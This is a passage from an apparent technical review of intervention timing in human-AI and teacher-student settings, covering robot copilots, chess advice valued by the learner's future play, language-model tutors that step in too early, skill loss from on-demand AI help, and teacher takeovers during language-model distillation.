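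Diffusion copilots have developed in parallel. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compresses the gradual removal of noise into a single step. With a laggy Lunar Lander pilot, this cut the computing time per action from about 14 milliseconds to 1 and raised successful landings from 76% to 88%. With a pilot whose only fault was to use too little thrust, the older copilot did better, at 93% against 80%. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) uses the diffusion ratio to control the handover of a car, triggered by predicted risk. McMahan also co-wrote *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), whose copilot plans a sequence of actions consistent with what the user has done so far instead of correcting one action at a time.

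In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a copilot that adds a small, limited correction to each of the operator's commands without trying to infer the goal. They trained it in simulation with an artificial operator that replays commands from less than five minutes of real operation. Sixteen people used it to mesh gears, thread nuts and insert pegs on a real robot arm. The copilot raised novices' success rate and made experienced operators faster. Constant correction evidently doesn't have to spoil a person's control, at least if the corrections are too small to change where the arm is going and the task demands sub-millimetre precision that people can't easily achieve.

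The pilot can also decide when the copilot acts, as in the quadrotor study. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 participants, who steered a wire through a 3D-printed model of a patient's arteries under X-ray imaging. Ten of them were specialists in procedures on the brain's blood vessels.

| Who controlled the wire | Reached the target artery |
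|---|---|
| Clinician by hand | 100% |
| Clinician through the robot | 95% |
| AI while the clinician held down a button | 97% |
| AI on a fixed section of the route | 92% |
| AI pushed, clinician rotated | 38% |
| AI alone | 23% |

The copilot failed three times out of four on its own, but it did little harm when clinicians chose when to use it. It also added little. Clinicians succeeded 97% of the time with it and 95% of the time using the robot without AI, and it didn't make them significantly faster. They rated their workload lowest in the two modes that gave the AI full control on part of the route, though no difference between individual modes was statistically significant.

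When the AI was pushing the wire and the clinician could only rotate it, the AI sometimes trapped the wire in the wrong branch. How control is divided matters as much as how often the AI acts. The AI had trained entirely in simulation, where it reached the target 81% of the time, so an automatic rule using value estimates from that training would probably have greatly overestimated the value of the AI's actions in the physical model.

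## Valuing an intervention by what the learner will do afterwards

TS2C and IDA value an action as if a teacher or an expert made every later decision, but the learner usually regains control soon afterwards. After an intervention, an expert might stay in control, or the learner might continue alone or with occasional further help. Each possibility gives a different value function, and the best action can depend on which one is used.

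Suppose a beginner at chess reaches a position with three reasonable moves. The table gives the chance of winning after each one, in percent.

| Move | If a strong chess program plays on | If the beginner plays on alone | If the beginner plays on with one more hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beginner's usual move | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| A daring sacrifice | 95 | 40 | 80 |
| A simple exchange of pieces | 85 | 60 | 65 |

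The sacrifice is the best move by the program's values, but it needs a precise follow-up, and a beginner left alone after it would do worse than after their usual move. The simple exchange raises the beginner's chances by 15 points. If the beginner can get one more hint for the follow-up, the sacrifice becomes the best choice again.

The same question comes up in training methods such as AggreVaTe, where the expert finishes the run after the learner has tried an action. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) shows that a flawed teacher should not always finish the run, because the learner then never sees how its own errors compound. The paper recommends a mixture of teacher and learner, since a learner that always finishes gets no benefit from what the teacher knows.

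### Choosing a single intervention

Saumik Narayanan and three colleagues study the case of a human who gets the controls back in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Their simplest setting allows the helper to replace at most one of the human's actions. Let $\pi_H$ be the human's policy. If the helper plays action *a* in state *s*, the human makes every later decision, so the expected return is $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$. Without the override it is $V^{\pi_H}(s)$. The gain from the override is therefore

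$$\Delta(s,a) = Q^{\pi_H}(s,a) - V^{\pi_H}(s),$$

which is the advantage of *a* under the human's own policy. The best override is the action with the highest $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$. In the example, that is the exchange, with a gain of 60 − 45 = 15.

This gain is how much the helper's action adds according to the learner's value function, whereas the value gap in TS2C is how much the student's action loses according to the teacher's. A helper can calculate this gain without knowing how to play well, provided it can predict how the learner will play.

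Choosing when to intervene is harder. Given a complete record of how the human would play, the state with the largest gain is not always the best place to intervene, although Narayanan and colleagues state that it is. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning in one position, and the best override would raise it to 70%. Later the player reaches a position with a 90% chance, which the best override would raise to 95%, but blunders there and loses. The first override has the larger gain, 20 percentage points against 5. But someone who knew about the blunder in advance would choose the second, because it replaces a certain loss with a 95% chance of winning.

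The gain at the moment of intervention is the right measure for a helper that cannot see ahead. An unassisted player's expected result does not change on average as the game goes on, so waiting brings no benefit in itself.

Such a helper still has to decide whether to use its only override now or save it. Narayanan and colleagues note that this is an optimal stopping problem, the standard problem of when to accept an offer if better ones may follow. The minimum gain the helper should accept falls as fewer moves remain. Suppose the available gain in each position is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 points, independently of the others. On the last move, the helper should accept any gain, and will get 5 points on average. One move before the last, it should therefore accept only a gain of more than 5. Two moves before the last, the minimum is 6.25, and three moves before, it is about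 7.

An assistant that stays silent now can still speak later, when it knows more. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI assistants that offer help unasked, calls this benefit the option value of waiting.

### Further interventions and a limited budget

If the helper can intervene again, the human no longer plays the rest of the game alone, so the correct values are those of the mixture of human and helper. But the mixture depends on the intervention rule, which the helper is trying to choose. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this circularity by continuing to use the human's values, which should be nearly right when interventions are rare.

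This approximation can miss moves like the beginner's sacrifice. The sacrifice is worth only 40 by the beginner's own values, so the helper never plays it, even if a second override would complete it and raise the chance of winning to 80. The roles are reversed in the two-step shortcut, where the teacher undervalued the student's first move because the teacher would have turned back halfway.

The approximation does have a reassuring property. As in *UOPD*, the total benefit of the help is a sum over the overrides alone:

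$$J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_H)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathcal{T}(s_k)\,\Delta(s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

If the values are correct and no override has a negative gain, the assisted human is guaranteed to do at least as well as the unassisted one, however often the helper steps in. The approximation does miss the extra return from plans that need several overrides in a row. A helper that plays the expert's favourite move can leave the human worse off, as the beginner's 40% after the sacrifice shows.

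A budget determines how large the gain must be to justify an intervention. Narayanan and colleagues limit the share of steps on which the helper may act to at most *B*, whereas Torrey and Taylor fixed the total number of pieces of advice. The approximate problem is to maximise the average gain without exceeding *B*. The solution is to rank states by their best available gain and intervene in the highest-ranked ones until the budget is used up, which is equivalent to intervening whenever that gain exceeds a threshold.

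Suppose five kinds of position are equally common, with gains of 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points. At *B* = 0.2, the helper acts only in the first kind. At *B* = 0.4, it acts in the first two, and the average gain per position is (12 + 6)/5 = 3.6 points. Intervening at random in 40% of positions would gain only 1.76. The threshold also shows how much each extra intervention would gain if the budget were slightly larger, because the next intervention would go to a position with about that gain. In TS2C, by contrast, somebody has to choose the threshold directly.

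### Helping simulated chess players

Chess is a convenient test because very large records of human games exist. Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess, an online chess site, with the players' ratings as an input. An 800-rated player is close to a beginner, and a 2400-rated one is very strong. For any rating in its range, the network predicts which move a player would make and how the game is likely to end.

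The first experiment used 100,000 randomly chosen positions at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400. In each position, the experimenters tried the move the human had played, the move preferred by Stockfish (one of the strongest chess programs), and the move with the highest value for a human of that rating. The network then played 64 games from each resulting position.

The learner-based move won more often than both alternatives at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2 percentage points for 800-rated players and about 0.3 points for 2400-rated players. Strong players can handle more of the positions that Stockfish's moves lead to, so it matters less whether a move is valued by the learner's later play or by Stockfish's.

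This comparison somewhat favoured the learner-based move, because the network that chose it also played the rest of the game. It also did not test when to suggest a move, only which one, because the positions were random.

In the second experiment, the helper could intervene throughout a game whenever the expected gain passed a threshold. The experimenters simulated 2,560 games for each combination of method, threshold and rating. For 800-rated players, learner-based advice did better than Stockfish's even when the helper intervened on as many as 50% of moves. For 2400-rated players, it did better only up to about 5% of moves, or two moves in a forty-move game. At every rating, Stockfish's advice did better once the helper intervened often enough.

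This crossover is what we would expect from the table for the beginner. Stockfish's values assume excellent play afterwards, and that assumption becomes more accurate as the helper makes more of the later moves. At a budget of 100%, Stockfish would play the whole game and the human's weaknesses would not matter. The crossover comes earlier for strong players, probably because their own play is already closer to what Stockfish assumes.

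### Twenty players and a selected set of positions

Narayanan and colleagues then tested single interventions on 20 people from local chess clubs, with ratings between 800 and 2400. Each person played 30 games against the network, for a total of 600. Each game began just after a move chosen by typical human play, Stockfish, or the learner-based rule. The person then played on alone, with three minutes plus two extra seconds per move.

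Below a rating of 2000, players won significantly more often after the learner-based move than after either alternative. At the lowest ratings, their win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher than after Stockfish's move. Above 2000, the learner-based move had no advantage over Stockfish's.

These large differences come from positions that were deliberately chosen to be unusual. In the simulation, the average advantage over Stockfish was at most about 2.5 points, and detecting an advantage that small in people could have taken tens of thousands of games. The experimenters therefore used 20 positions for each rating in which the simulation predicted an advantage of at least 20 points over both alternatives. The study is good evidence that such positions exist for weaker players, but it doesn't measure how much the method would help in an ordinary game.

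Selecting positions with a large predicted difference also selects for prediction errors. With 64 simulated games per move, chance alone can put one of two equally good moves 20 points ahead in about 1% of positions, and there were 100,000 positions per rating to choose from. The real advantage in the selected positions should therefore usually be smaller than predicted. This may explain the result for strong players. Their average advantage in the simulation was tiny, so a predicted gap of 20 points was more likely to be a prediction error.

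This explanation can't account for the result for weak players, because the real gap was larger than predicted. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that their simulation overestimated how well weak players do after Stockfish's moves. One possible reason is that the network learned from players who had found those moves themselves. A beginner who plays a brilliant sacrifice in a recorded game has probably seen the follow-up, but one who gets the move from a helper may have no idea why it was good.

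Every participant had to accept the suggested move because it was already on the board, so the results don't show how often people would follow such advice. The study also didn't test repeated interventions or how to choose when to intervene.

### Ranking advice by the gap to an optimal player

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021; journal version 2026) instead uses the values of an optimal player. Its algorithm searches records of human play for a simple tip of the form "in this situation, do that". By the performance difference lemma, a person's shortfall from optimal play is the sum of the value lost at each of their moves, compared with the best move and assuming optimal play afterwards. The best tip reduces this sum the most.

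Bastani and colleagues calculate this from existing records by assuming that following the tip hardly changes which situations come up later. Under this assumption, a tip's benefit is the average improvement in the optimal player's action values.

In the beginner's position, this assumption fails for the sacrifice but holds for the exchange. By the strong program's values, the sacrifice is better than the usual move by 95 − 70 = 25 points and the exchange is better by 15, so the method would recommend the sacrifice. But the beginner's later mistakes lose 95 − 40 = 55 points after the sacrifice, compared with 70 − 45 = 25 after the usual move. The extra 30 points turn the estimated gain of 25 into a loss of 5. The full lemma includes those 30 points, but the approximation omits them because the mistakes happen in positions the beginner wouldn't otherwise have reached. After the exchange, later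 mistakes still lose 25 points, so the estimated gain of 15 is exact.

Narayanan and colleagues criticise the method for assuming good play after the advice. The objection is fair for chess, where one move can lead to a much harder game, but it matters less in tasks where the advice leaves later decisions about as hard as before. Bastani and colleagues report that situations did not shift much in their own task.

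That task was a game in which participants assigned chopping, cooking and plating to virtual kitchen staff and tried to finish four burgers quickly. In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and then four without the chef. Some saw the algorithm's tip, "Server should cook twice". Others saw either the tip that earlier players recommended most often or a tip based on where people most often differed from the optimal policy. A control group saw no tip about the new situation.

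With the algorithm's tip, 19% of players reached optimal play in the final round, compared with less than 1% in every other group. That group averaged 37.1 steps, where the optimum was 34. Players without a tip took four rounds to match this group's first-round performance. The tip based on frequent differences, "Sous-chef should plate twice", made players slower than no tip. It concerned a stage of the game when little could still be gained or lost.

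The easier version, where the chef stayed for all three rounds, had 1,317 participants. Among players given the algorithm's tip, 35% reached optimal play, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

This is good evidence that choosing advice for people by values works better than choosing it by counts of disagreement, as Xue and colleagues found for artificial students. It doesn't settle whose values to use, because no group received a tip based on the learner's own future play.

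People also have to accept the advice. More players followed the tip from earlier players, "Server should cook once", than the algorithm's better tip. The server cooks slowly, so having the server cook twice seemed wrong, especially to people who had just learned to avoid it. A learner-based value function could include the chance that a person ignores or misapplies a tip, but neither study does this.

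### When should a language-model tutor speak?

A tutor built on a language model usually replies to everything a student writes. Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, argue that such a tutor should first decide whether the student needs help at all. They define the *intervention value* of an action *a* in a tutoring situation *x* as

$$\mathrm{IV}(x,a)=\mu(x,a)-\mu(x,a_0),$$

where μ is the student's expected progress and $a_0$ means not intervening. The active options include a hint, a correction of the arithmetic, and a request to justify the answer.

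To estimate an intervention's value, the researchers generate a standard message for each option and have a simulated student respond to each message several times. A judge model scores each response 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none. If four responses to a hint score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and four responses without it score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the averages are 0.75 and 0.5. The hint's value is the difference, 0.25.

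Like the gain in chess, this value depends on what the student does next rather than on what an expert would do. But it takes into account only the student's next reply, so a hint that produces a correct next line and leaves the student confused for the rest of the problem would score well.

The baseline in this system, "not intervening", means acknowledging the student's answer and moving on. When the answer is wrong, the system is therefore comparing help with approving a mistake. It has no option to stay silent while the student looks for the error, although that may often be the best choice.

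In existing tutoring data, nearly half of the recommended interventions had zero or negative value. Pal and colleagues attribute this to annotators seeing the correct answer, which made intervening look justified. As evidence, they note that labels taken from existing dialogues had lower values than labels for separately generated easier and harder problems. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the annotating model received the correct answer in both cases, and the separately generated examples included student errors written for the purpose, so there was more to correct.

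The tutor learns from these labels, but weights each recommended intervention by its estimated value, or by zero if that value is negative. Labels that recommend not intervening keep their full weight. During use, the tutor doesn't re-estimate intervention values. In one version, it intervenes only if its policy makes the best active option at least 1.28 times as probable as not intervening. This threshold is a ratio of probabilities, so it doesn't translate directly into student progress.

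In the main test, a simulated student worked through easy, medium and hard versions of a problem over 20 turns in total. SocraticLM and StratL are earlier methods for guiding students with questions.

| Tutor | Sessions with all three solved | Average turns | Sessions with a needless intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model told to ask guiding questions | 21.6% | 18.0 | 88.0% |
| SocraticLM | 37.6% | 14.9 | 42.0% |
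| StratL-style steering | 44.0% | 15.1 | 76.8% |
| DICE with the probability threshold above | 56.4% | 11.9 | 2.8% |

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from intervention values. With the probability threshold removed, 53.2% of sessions were still fully solved and only 3.6% had needless interventions. The published tests of complete sessions don't include a version trained on the same labels without the value weights. The DICE policy model also takes the reference solution and answer as inputs, which should make it much easier to tell when a student is already right.

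A tutor that intervenes less can let more mistakes pass. On single problems, DICE accepted wrong responses 34% to 39% of the time. An older tutor trained on human-written dialogues did so 13% of the time, but it intervened needlessly far more often. In the longer sessions, a separate checking step prevented DICE from accepting any wrong final answers. Without that step, the rate was 29%.

### How often model teachers step in too soon

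Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, measured what language models do when they are free to wait. Their benchmark has 1,500 problems, split equally among mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A small language model acts as the student and first works through each problem alone, so the researchers know whether that attempt succeeds. A teacher model then reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it can either wait or send the one message it is allowed per problem.

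Four teacher models intervened on 90% of problems, when an average of only 18% of the reasoning was visible. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student had solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. Both typically intervened before seeing 100 characters.

When the teacher models were shown the whole attempt and told whether it was correct, they intervened on 54% of problems, on average 56% of the way through the attempt. They intervened on fewer than 3% of successful attempts, so they can evidently hold back when they have information showing that help is unnecessary. Their mistake is to intervene before they have any such information. This ignores the option value of waiting, which carries no penalty in this set-up and preserves the one message they can send.

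The early interventions still helped on balance. They turned 25.5% of the attempts from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, a net gain of 20 points per intervention. With full information, the net gain was 30 points. Multiplying by the intervention rates gives an overall improvement of roughly 18 points for the early interventions and 16 for those made with full information. So teachers with full information achieved almost as much while intervening about 40% less often.

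These gains probably include some luck. The student's answers vary from run to run, so a second attempt without help would also correct some wrong answers. This inflates the figure especially for the fully informed teachers, because they intervened almost entirely on failed attempts, which could only improve. Pal and colleagues handle this better by simulating several fresh continuations both with and without help.

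Teo and colleagues also had 50 people act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Those who read the reasoning piece by piece stepped in on 74% of attempts, on average 74% of the way through. The models stepped in on 94% of attempts, on average 24% of the way through. On the six puzzles the student could solve, people stepped in 37% of the time and the models 72%. The models revealed the full solution in 14.2% of their messages, and people did so in 5.4% of theirs.

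People are not a perfect standard either. Even when they knew the student had succeeded, they intervened 40% of the time, sometimes to praise the answer or point out a flaw in the reasoning. A measure based only on correct answers would count all of these messages as needless.

*MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) found the same tendency in different models. It asked nine open models to choose a coach's next move in 7,711 turns of tutoring dialogue. Silence was the right choice in 41.7% of turns, but the models chose it in only 6.6% of those turns. A language model had written both the dialogues and the plans that defined the right moves, so the result shows how far the models depart from one theory of good coaching, not whether silence would have helped a student more.

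### Better results now or learning that lasts

Every value function so far treats the learner's policy as fixed. $V^{\pi_H}$ is based on how the learner plays today, so it leaves out what an intervention might teach them or prevent them from learning. Suppose an override gains a player 5 points in the current game but replaces practice that would have gained them 1 point in each of the next 20 games. The player ends up 15 points worse off, but the rule values the override at 5 points because it leaves out the lost practice.

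The studies above mostly measured immediate performance. The 20 chess players' results came from the games in which they received help. In the kitchen game, the tip stayed on the screen in every round, so the final scores are for assisted play. DICE's results count problems solved with the tutor present. Teo and colleagues did test their student on 300 related problems without a teacher, and found no significant improvement from the earlier help. But their student was a model whose weights never changed, so it could benefit from that help only by rereading the earlier episode.

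Help looks less beneficial in experiments that later take it away from people. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had some participants solve twelve fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then three without it. On the last three, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems (20% compared with 11%).

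The difference was partly an artefact of excluding people who solved too few of the early problems. This removed weak participants from the unassisted group, but not weak participants who got the answers from the AI. In a second experiment with a separate entry test, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% and was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not.

The harm was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the unassisted group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't prove that hints are harmless. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Making help easier to request increased its use, and participants who requested it did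 worse once it was removed. Both studies tested people immediately afterwards, so neither shows how long the effect lasts.

A 12-week chess experiment with more than 200 students comes closer to measuring lasting skill. All students received automatic alerts at critical moments. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, these alerts signaled that the position contained an important opportunity but didn't reveal the move. After the student moved, the system confirmed the choice or showed what they had missed. One group also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move.

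Students with the button played better during training but worse when tested without AI. One of the experimenters reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that these students improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, compared with 64% for students who had only the alerts. They also played 24% fewer training games, and their requests rose from about 5 per game in the first week to 11 in the last. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, the difference in performance persisted in tests several weeks after training ended.

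The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that alerts are better than ordinary practice. The button also both let students decide when to get help and gave them the answer. A version in which the system revealed moves at critical moments would separate these effects and be much closer to the overrides in the other chess study.

The loss of learning came from requests in positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This is a potential problem for a rule that intervenes where the gain is largest according to the learner's own values, because it favors positions in which the player would probably choose a poor move but could handle what follows a good one. Those may often be the positions from which the player would learn most by thinking.

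One way to reduce this conflict is to use the values to find the position with the largest gain, then alert the player there and let them look for the right move. This would probably win fewer of the games played with the helper than an override would, since some players will still miss the move. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the player will have the helper later. An alert makes more sense for a chess student who has to play the next tournament alone than for a drone pilot with a permanent copilot, who loses little by relying on it.

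## Deciding when no value function is available

Every rule that compares values needs data to estimate them from. TS2C learns its teacher's values from a reward at every step, but some tasks don't provide one. A robot arm pressing a memory module into a slot may get only one signal, at the end, showing whether the module is seated, and a language model halfway through a proof gets no score for the paragraph it just wrote.

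In principle, a researcher can still measure the missing value. The value of a half-finished answer is the share of its continuations that end correctly, so the student could finish the answer many times, with and without the teacher's correction. DICE did something similar for single replies. But running these continuations takes time. By deciding before the action, without any continuations, *UOPD* cut training time by 13.8% on household tasks and 36.5% on a shopping task, compared with a method that runs paired student continuations to check each correction.

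### Learning the values from a person's judgements

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan (2025) still compare values but learn them from human feedback. The teacher in their method, AGSA, is a person who may be tired, inexperienced or working over a slow connection. Xue, An and Yan assume that such a person is better at comparing two stretches of driving than at driving.

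A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to call the person. It estimates the long-term value of calling, $Q_g(s,1)$, and of leaving the student in control, $Q_g(s,0)$, and calls if the first is higher. The person then drives for four steps and says whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one.

A reward model turns the second kind of answer into a number for each step. If $R(\sigma)$ is the total learned reward over a stretch σ, the model predicts that the person will prefer σ to σ′ with probability

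$$P[\sigma\succ\sigma']=\frac{e^{R(\sigma)}}{e^{R(\sigma)}+e^{R(\sigma')}}.$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the prediction is 73%. Training adjusts the learned rewards until the predictions fit the person's answers. The gating agent then receives 0.03 times the learned reward, plus the person's verdict on each call. Its values are based on the person and the student continuing to share control, so AGSA avoids the two-step shortcut's problematic assumption that the teacher will make every later decision.

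In AGSA, the student gets no task reward. It receives −1 for the step before each call and 0 for its other steps, and it never trains on the person's driving. A student that learns only to avoid interventions may learn to do nothing, like the lunar lander that stayed in the air. AGSA guards against this by letting the person also approve calls made when the student is stuck, so doing nothing should eventually trigger a call.

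One weakness in the gating agent's training is that, in the simulated experiments, a needless call receives a verdict of 0, the same as making no call. Only the learned reward can discourage such calls, and it is trained on stretches of human driving, which provide little information about the student's driving. The learned reward may be good enough for a yes-or-no decision, but it is too unreliable to teach control. When Xue, An and Yan used it to train the student directly, the student scored −3 on the Hopper task, compared with 94 for the full method.

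The guarantee is that the mixture's return is at least the better of the two drivers' returns minus $2\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state and action. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.005 allows a loss of 100, the whole range of possible returns. Comparisons also can't establish that $\varepsilon_r$ is small, because adding the same amount to every step's reward leaves comparisons between equally long stretches unchanged.

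In the MuJoCo experiments, trained policies stood in for people. The weakest reached about 20%, 15% and 40% of the reference performance on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, while their students scored 94, 114 and 83 on a scale where 100 is the reference. So a student can far surpass a weak teacher if the judgements are good. But the experimenters computed the preferences from the true rewards and the verdicts from the stand-in policy's values, so these tests used the information that AGSA is meant to do without.

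The test with real people is more relevant. College students with little or no experience of MetaDrive supervised a car as it learned to drive, with random control delays to simulate remote operation. In RLIF, an earlier method, a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The learner receives the same −1 before each takeover.

| Method | Steps that needed the person | Safety cost during training | Success in test drives | Safety cost per test drive |
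|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 19% | 3.90 |
| Calls that imitate human timing | 47% | 66 | 0% | 1.92 |
| AGSA | 39.5% | 51 | 40% | 5.78 |

AGSA doubled RLIF's success rate with less than half of the human effort. Its student had a higher safety cost per test drive, but it also drove further, and its safety cost relative to return was about the same as RLIF's. Participants rated the concentration required at 1.6 out of 5 for AGSA and 4.7 for RLIF. These results are evidence that the gating agent times interventions better than distracted people do, but a 40% success rate is too low to show that 20,000 steps of such training produce a safe driver.

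### Taking over when progress stalls

A robot can waste a person's time without doing anything dangerous. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that most human takeovers in robot training happen because the robot isn't making progress, so their system is designed to detect this.

It replaces the missing reward with a progress label. In a successful recorded attempt of *T* steps, step *t* gets the label *t*/(*T*−1), which rises evenly from 0 to 1. Every step of a failed attempt gets 0. A network trained mainly on these labels and the final outcomes estimates the value $V_t$ of the current camera image and instruction. The labels are crude, because a failed attempt may have gone well until its last few steps, but they require only a record of which attempts succeeded.

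A low value alone does not trigger a takeover, since good attempts also pass through awkward moments, such as regrasping an object. The system looks at the recent trend. With $\Delta V$ for the change in value over one step, it computes

$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7}0.9^{\,i}\,(0.005-\Delta V_{t-i}).$$

Each term is the shortfall from an expected gain of 0.005 per step, and older steps have less weight. A second network predicts $R_t$, a logistic function converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1, and the robot's recovery policy takes over at a score of 0.5.

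The logistic function equals 0.5 at zero, so the trigger fires when the weighted average gain over the last eight steps is 0.005 or below. The factor $1-V_t$ can't change the sign of $R_t$, so with exact predictions it has no effect on the decision. If the value has been rising by 0.01 per step and then drops by 0.01 once, $R_t$ stays negative and the robot continues, but the trigger fires if the value stops changing.

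The expected gain per step depends on task length. One successful insertion of a memory module took 42 steps, an average gain of about 0.024 per step, so the trigger would fire at roughly a fifth of normal progress. Folding a towel took 95 steps, which puts the trigger at about half of normal progress. A 200-step task would gain only 0.005 per step even when everything was going well, so the trigger would fire constantly. Like ε in TS2C, this threshold needs retuning for each kind of task.

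Once triggered, the system searches a memory of past recoveries for the situation most similar to the current one, sets the high-value state that followed it as the goal, and takes eight actions towards it. It never compares the value of these actions with the value of those the student would have taken. A human can still step in if the recovery fails.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with five tasks, including inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They added it to HiL-SERL, an existing training system in which a person makes the corrections.

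| Training method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HiL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HiL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human work is large and appeared in all five tasks. The gain in success is less certain. The paper's 8.6% figure is relative and amounts to 7 more successes in 100 test attempts, which chance could easily produce. The intervention rate counts only the steps a person controlled and excludes the recovery policy's takeovers, so the student may not have kept any more of its own exploration than before.

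The choice of recovery goal probably matters as well as the timing. Without the remembered goals, the trigger classified situations just as accurately, but success on two of the tasks fell from 95% to 85%.

### Disagreement between two language models

In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher corrects every token (a word or part of a word) using its own probabilities. This trains the student on text it would actually produce, but one early error can spoil everything after it. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the teacher's corrections then lose their usefulness. After the student makes a mistake, the teacher's probabilities are split between "Wait", which would start a correction, and words such as "So", which would continue the faulty argument. The student gets conflicting signals and never sees a complete recovery, which a takeover by the teacher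 provides.

MAESTRO, the method in *From Dissonance to Orchestration*, takes over when the two models disagree enough about what comes next. At each token it computes

$$\text{disagreement}=1-C\,B.$$

*C* is the share of the teacher's probability on its leading candidates that goes to words also among the student's leading candidates. *B* is the sum of $\sqrt{p_T\,p_S}$ over the teacher's leading candidates. It measures how similarly the two models divide their probability among those candidates, and equals 1 when the probabilities are identical.

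Suppose the teacher splits its probability 80/20 between two words and the student has both among its candidates, so *C* is 1. If the student's split is 50/50, *B* is 0.95 and the disagreement is 0.05. If the split is 20/80, *B* is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.20. MAESTRO averages these disagreement scores over a paragraph, with extra weight on the opening words, and hands over to the teacher if the average exceeds 0.10, or 0.14 for a smaller student. The greater the disagreement, the more paragraphs the teacher writes. The teacher may take over at most twice, and the text ends after the last takeover.

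This rule does not check whether the student's paragraph was correct, but it still worked quite well on eight sets of mathematics problems. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 47.1% after training with MAESTRO, 41.2% after ordinary distillation and 45.2% after Relay-OPD, which hands over when it detects a failed line of reasoning. MAESTRO's training texts were also 67% shorter than those in ordinary distillation.

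The lead over Relay-OPD is fragile. The experimenters tried three other values for the extra weight on opening words and three for how quickly that weight fades. All six versions scored below Relay-OPD on the same problems, averaging between 43.4% and 44.6%. It would be surprising if the rule worked only at one exact setting, so part of the lead may come from chance differences between training runs and from choosing the setting after seeing the test scores.

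More help from the teacher didn't always improve accuracy. In a separate test with very short answers, peak accuracy was 67.0% without takeovers, 68.5% when the teacher wrote 15.6% of the text, and 64.5% when it wrote 31.5%. But extensive help kept performance from collapsing later in training.

With a fixed threshold, a small error in the estimated disagreement can also switch control completely. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* makes the takeover random instead. If *s* is the estimated disagreement for a turn, the teacher takes over with probability *s*/(1+*s*), which is 9% at *s* = 0.1, 50% at *s* = 1 and 80% at *s* = 4. Even a student that departs strongly from its teacher therefore sometimes gets to try its own action. The method beat the strongest earlier distillation method on every benchmark in the paper.

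### When a trigger that ignores value still helps

UOPD's agents act over many turns, for example by giving text commands in a simulated house. UOPD usually measures uncertainty by the teacher's confidence in the student's proposed action, computed as the average log-probability the teacher gives to the action's words. When confidence is low, the teacher takes over. This is essentially EGPO's disagreement rule with a moving threshold. UOPD sets a target takeover rate, such as 30% of turns at the start and 5% later, and picks the threshold that would have produced that rate on recent turns.

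Why should such a trigger raise the return? *UOPD* gives an exact answer in its first theorem. Write $a^T_k$ for the teacher's action at step *k* and $a^S_k$ for the student's proposal. Without discounting,

$$J(\pi_b)-J(\pi_s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_k \mathcal{T}_k\,\big(Q^{\pi_s}(s_k,a^T_k)-Q^{\pi_s}(s_k,a^S_k)\big)\Big].$$

The proof applies the performance difference lemma with the student as the point of comparison. The student's advantages average to zero over all its proposals in a given state, so the proposals that the trigger accepts contribute the negative of what the rejected ones would have contributed. Each takeover therefore contributes the value of the teacher's action minus the value of the proposal it replaced. Both values assume that the student acts alone from then on.

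If the average of these differences is at least some positive number *m*, the gain is at least *m* times the expected number of takeovers. The paper calls this condition average recoverability. It allows some corrections to make things worse, as long as corrections on average have higher downstream value than the actions they replace.

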